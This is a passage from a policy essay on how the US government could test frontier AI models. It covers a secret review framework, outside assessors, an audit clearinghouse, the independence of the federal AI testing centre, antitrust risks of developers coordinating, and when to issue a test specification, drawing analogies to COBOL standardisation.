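In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. Stan argued that secrecy helped the big companies that had read it, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Those developers are exempt for now, which limits the harm to them, but they would be at a disadvantage if the government extended the framework to open models at short notice.

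The government could fix most of this by publishing the access rules, what the threshold means, the number of attempts, the tools allowed and some retired tasks, while keeping the live tasks secret. Developers would then know roughly what the NSA was measuring without being able to train on the answers.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further, proposing that federal agencies publish a scale of hazard levels, and the safeguards each level requires, within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and would copy how the government already ranks nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Six months seems optimistic given how far apart OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions still are, although the agencies would not need the two companies to agree.

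### Proposals for outside assessors

Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), criticises the order because the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside experts to catch the agency's errors. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. The government would still make the final decision, as it does when it authorises cloud services under FedRAMP.

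These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. But they do depend on the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would both choose and pay them, so a centre that often contradicted the NSA could worry about its next contract. The centres would therefore be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting a political decision.

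Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The order contains none, so an electricity company that the government turns down cannot tell whether it was unsuitable or merely less well connected. With published criteria, it could argue its case.

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh would rely on private auditors. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), they propose a federal body that would work as follows:

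1. The clearinghouse sets minimum standards for auditors and accredits those that meet them.
2. Developers that choose to join pay fees into the system.
3. When a developer needs an audit, the clearinghouse decides which auditor does it.

The third step matters most. An auditor that a developer hires directly has a reason to be lenient, since the developer may respond to a harsh report by hiring someone else the next year. The developer can't do this if the clearinghouse assigns the work.

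But developers could decline to join, and those expecting a bad report would have the most reason to do so. A law, a large customer or an insurer would have to make membership worthwhile. The clearinghouse would also remain a federal body. Garcia and Siegel Singh favour private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions on the courts' deference to agencies and the president's power over them have weakened agencies' independence. A president who can pressure an agency could also pressure a clearinghouse, though it would be harder to influence each auditor's findings than those of a single government office.

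Developers disagree about how much power a checker should have. According to 高, Google wants a federally supervised, industry-backed body to verify voluntary audits. Anthropic wants compulsory tests and supports letting the government block dangerous models. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt a single national standard, preferably after several states have passed similar laws that Congress can copy.

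These arrangements would do little about models that developers use only internally unless the checker could get inside the company. The hazard-scale proposal would station independent examiners there, much as the government supervises large banks and nuclear plants, so they might see a dangerous model months before its release. The examiners would need safeguards against becoming too friendly with the people they work beside, such as moving to another developer every few years.

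### Is CAISSI independent enough?

CAISI is the obvious candidate to write or run a common US test because it already evaluates models for both safety and capability. But Congress allocates it only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and its leadership has been unstable. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been running CAISI.

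In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI.

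The following month, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, quoted two former officials who said the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on the risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

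There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISSI result. The more serious problem is that the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, so outsiders have little to check. Members of Congress began asking why in August. That month, the Commerce Department removed an explicit ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to an October letter from Senator Wyden's office (2026). The letter was mainly about the census, but the policy matters here because NIST is part of the department.

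The COBOL testers worked under much less pressure. The Navy's report named IBM and described every discrepancy, but a president was unlikely to care whether IBM's compiler gave the right warning about an indexed file. AI test results can affect companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the government may have other disputes with those companies. The administration that blacklisted Anthropic in February also made it take two models offline in June. Fears about the models' hacking ability may well have justified the order, but without published results, outsiders can't easily rule out a political motive.

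Congress could reduce this suspicion by giving CAISI's director a fixed term and requiring the centre to publish a summary of every evaluation, with secret details removed, by a set date. These rules would not stop a determined White House from interfering, but they would make interference easier to notice.

### Can rivals cooperate without breaking antitrust law?

COBOL depended on competitors meeting and agreeing on a text, and AI developers who do the same risk a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in San Francisco. They accused the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development, which would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

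Much of the case rests on public statements. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies said the same day that they agreed. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees at several developers said that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation.

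The legal risk probably depends on what the companies agree on. COBOL's manufacturers agreed on a language but kept competing on computers and compilers, and none promised to sell fewer machines. An agreement between AI companies to report refusals in the same way, or to use the same test software, would be similar. A private agreement not to release models above a certain threshold looks more like a limit on what customers can buy, even if its purpose is safety.

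Amodei had foreseen the problem and wrote that the government could mediate talks between developers or "at least enable" them. Government sponsorship can help, depending on its form. American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would restrict competition. But in 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, and said that the knowledge or approval of government employees would not have given their private agreement immunity. Congress would have had to authorise it.

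Handing the work to a private standards body would not remove the risk either. Makers of steel electrical conduit once packed a standards association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit, a rival product. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity, even though many state and local governments routinely adopted the association's code as law.

The safest arrangement is therefore for developers to supply evidence and comments while an agency sets the threshold. This also prevents developers from quietly agreeing on a threshold that suits them all, which is the weakness of letting them write the text. The August framework partly fits this pattern, since federal agencies wrote it after consulting the companies. But because it is secret, it is harder for a court or a customer to see who decided what.

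### Should the specification come early or wait for better tests?

COBOL-60 was ambiguous in places, but it gave manufacturers a common core to build on. If the Defense Department had waited for the more basic standards that Haverty and Patrick wanted, IBM might well have established its own language first.

In Europe, regulators could start working with the AI code of practice while most of the formal standards for high-risk systems were still unfinished. This suggests that a rough text can be useful while a better one is late, though the comparison is imperfect because the formal standards cover different products and carry more legal weight.

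An early text can also prepare the way for a stronger one. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the government benchmark in Trump's order lays the groundwork for compulsory rules, even though the order itself rules out a licence.

The main argument for waiting is that scores still depend too much on the grader and the test settings. A government that based a threshold on such scores could block a safe model or, worse, reassure people about a dangerous one. Ada and GOSIP also show the risk of requiring something before good products exist.

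The harm done by an early, crude test depends partly on how developers use it. Suppose they plan to release 60 advanced models over three years, and six of these are too dangerous to release without more safeguards. The developers' own checks would catch 40 per cent of the dangerous models. A crude common test would catch 50 per cent, but would also wrongly delay a tenth of the 54 safe models. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the errors of the two kinds of check are independent.

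| | Dangerous models caught | Safe models delayed by the common test |
|---|---|---|
| Wait three years and rely on developers' checks | 2.4 | 0 |
| Use the crude test as well as developers' checks | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Use the crude test instead of developers' checks | 3.0 | 5.4 |

If developers keep their own checks, the common test catches 1.8 more dangerous models and causes three needless delays for each. If developers drop their checks, the test catches only 0.6 more and causes nine needless delays for each. If the developers' checks would have caught more than half of the dangerous models, replacing those checks with the common test would make the public less safe. An early specification should therefore set a minimum and state that passing does not excuse a developer from further testing.

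Revising an AI specification should also be less disruptive than revising COBOL, because changes to COBOL could break working programs. Developers replace their models every few months anyway, so adopting a new test mostly involves running it on the next model and losing some comparability with old scores. Evaluators can limit that loss by running both versions of the test on a few models.

This favours writing some of the specification soon, but not all of it at once. Rules on how to report a test or count refusals need no scientific breakthrough, and agencies could issue them now. Danger thresholds are more uncertain, so the first ones should be provisional, err on the side of caution for the worst harms, and have an expiry date. COBOL's designers meant it as a stopgap, but it stayed in use without anybody having to decide to keep it. If a threshold lapsed after 12 months, its authors would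 have to check whether the evidence still supported it.
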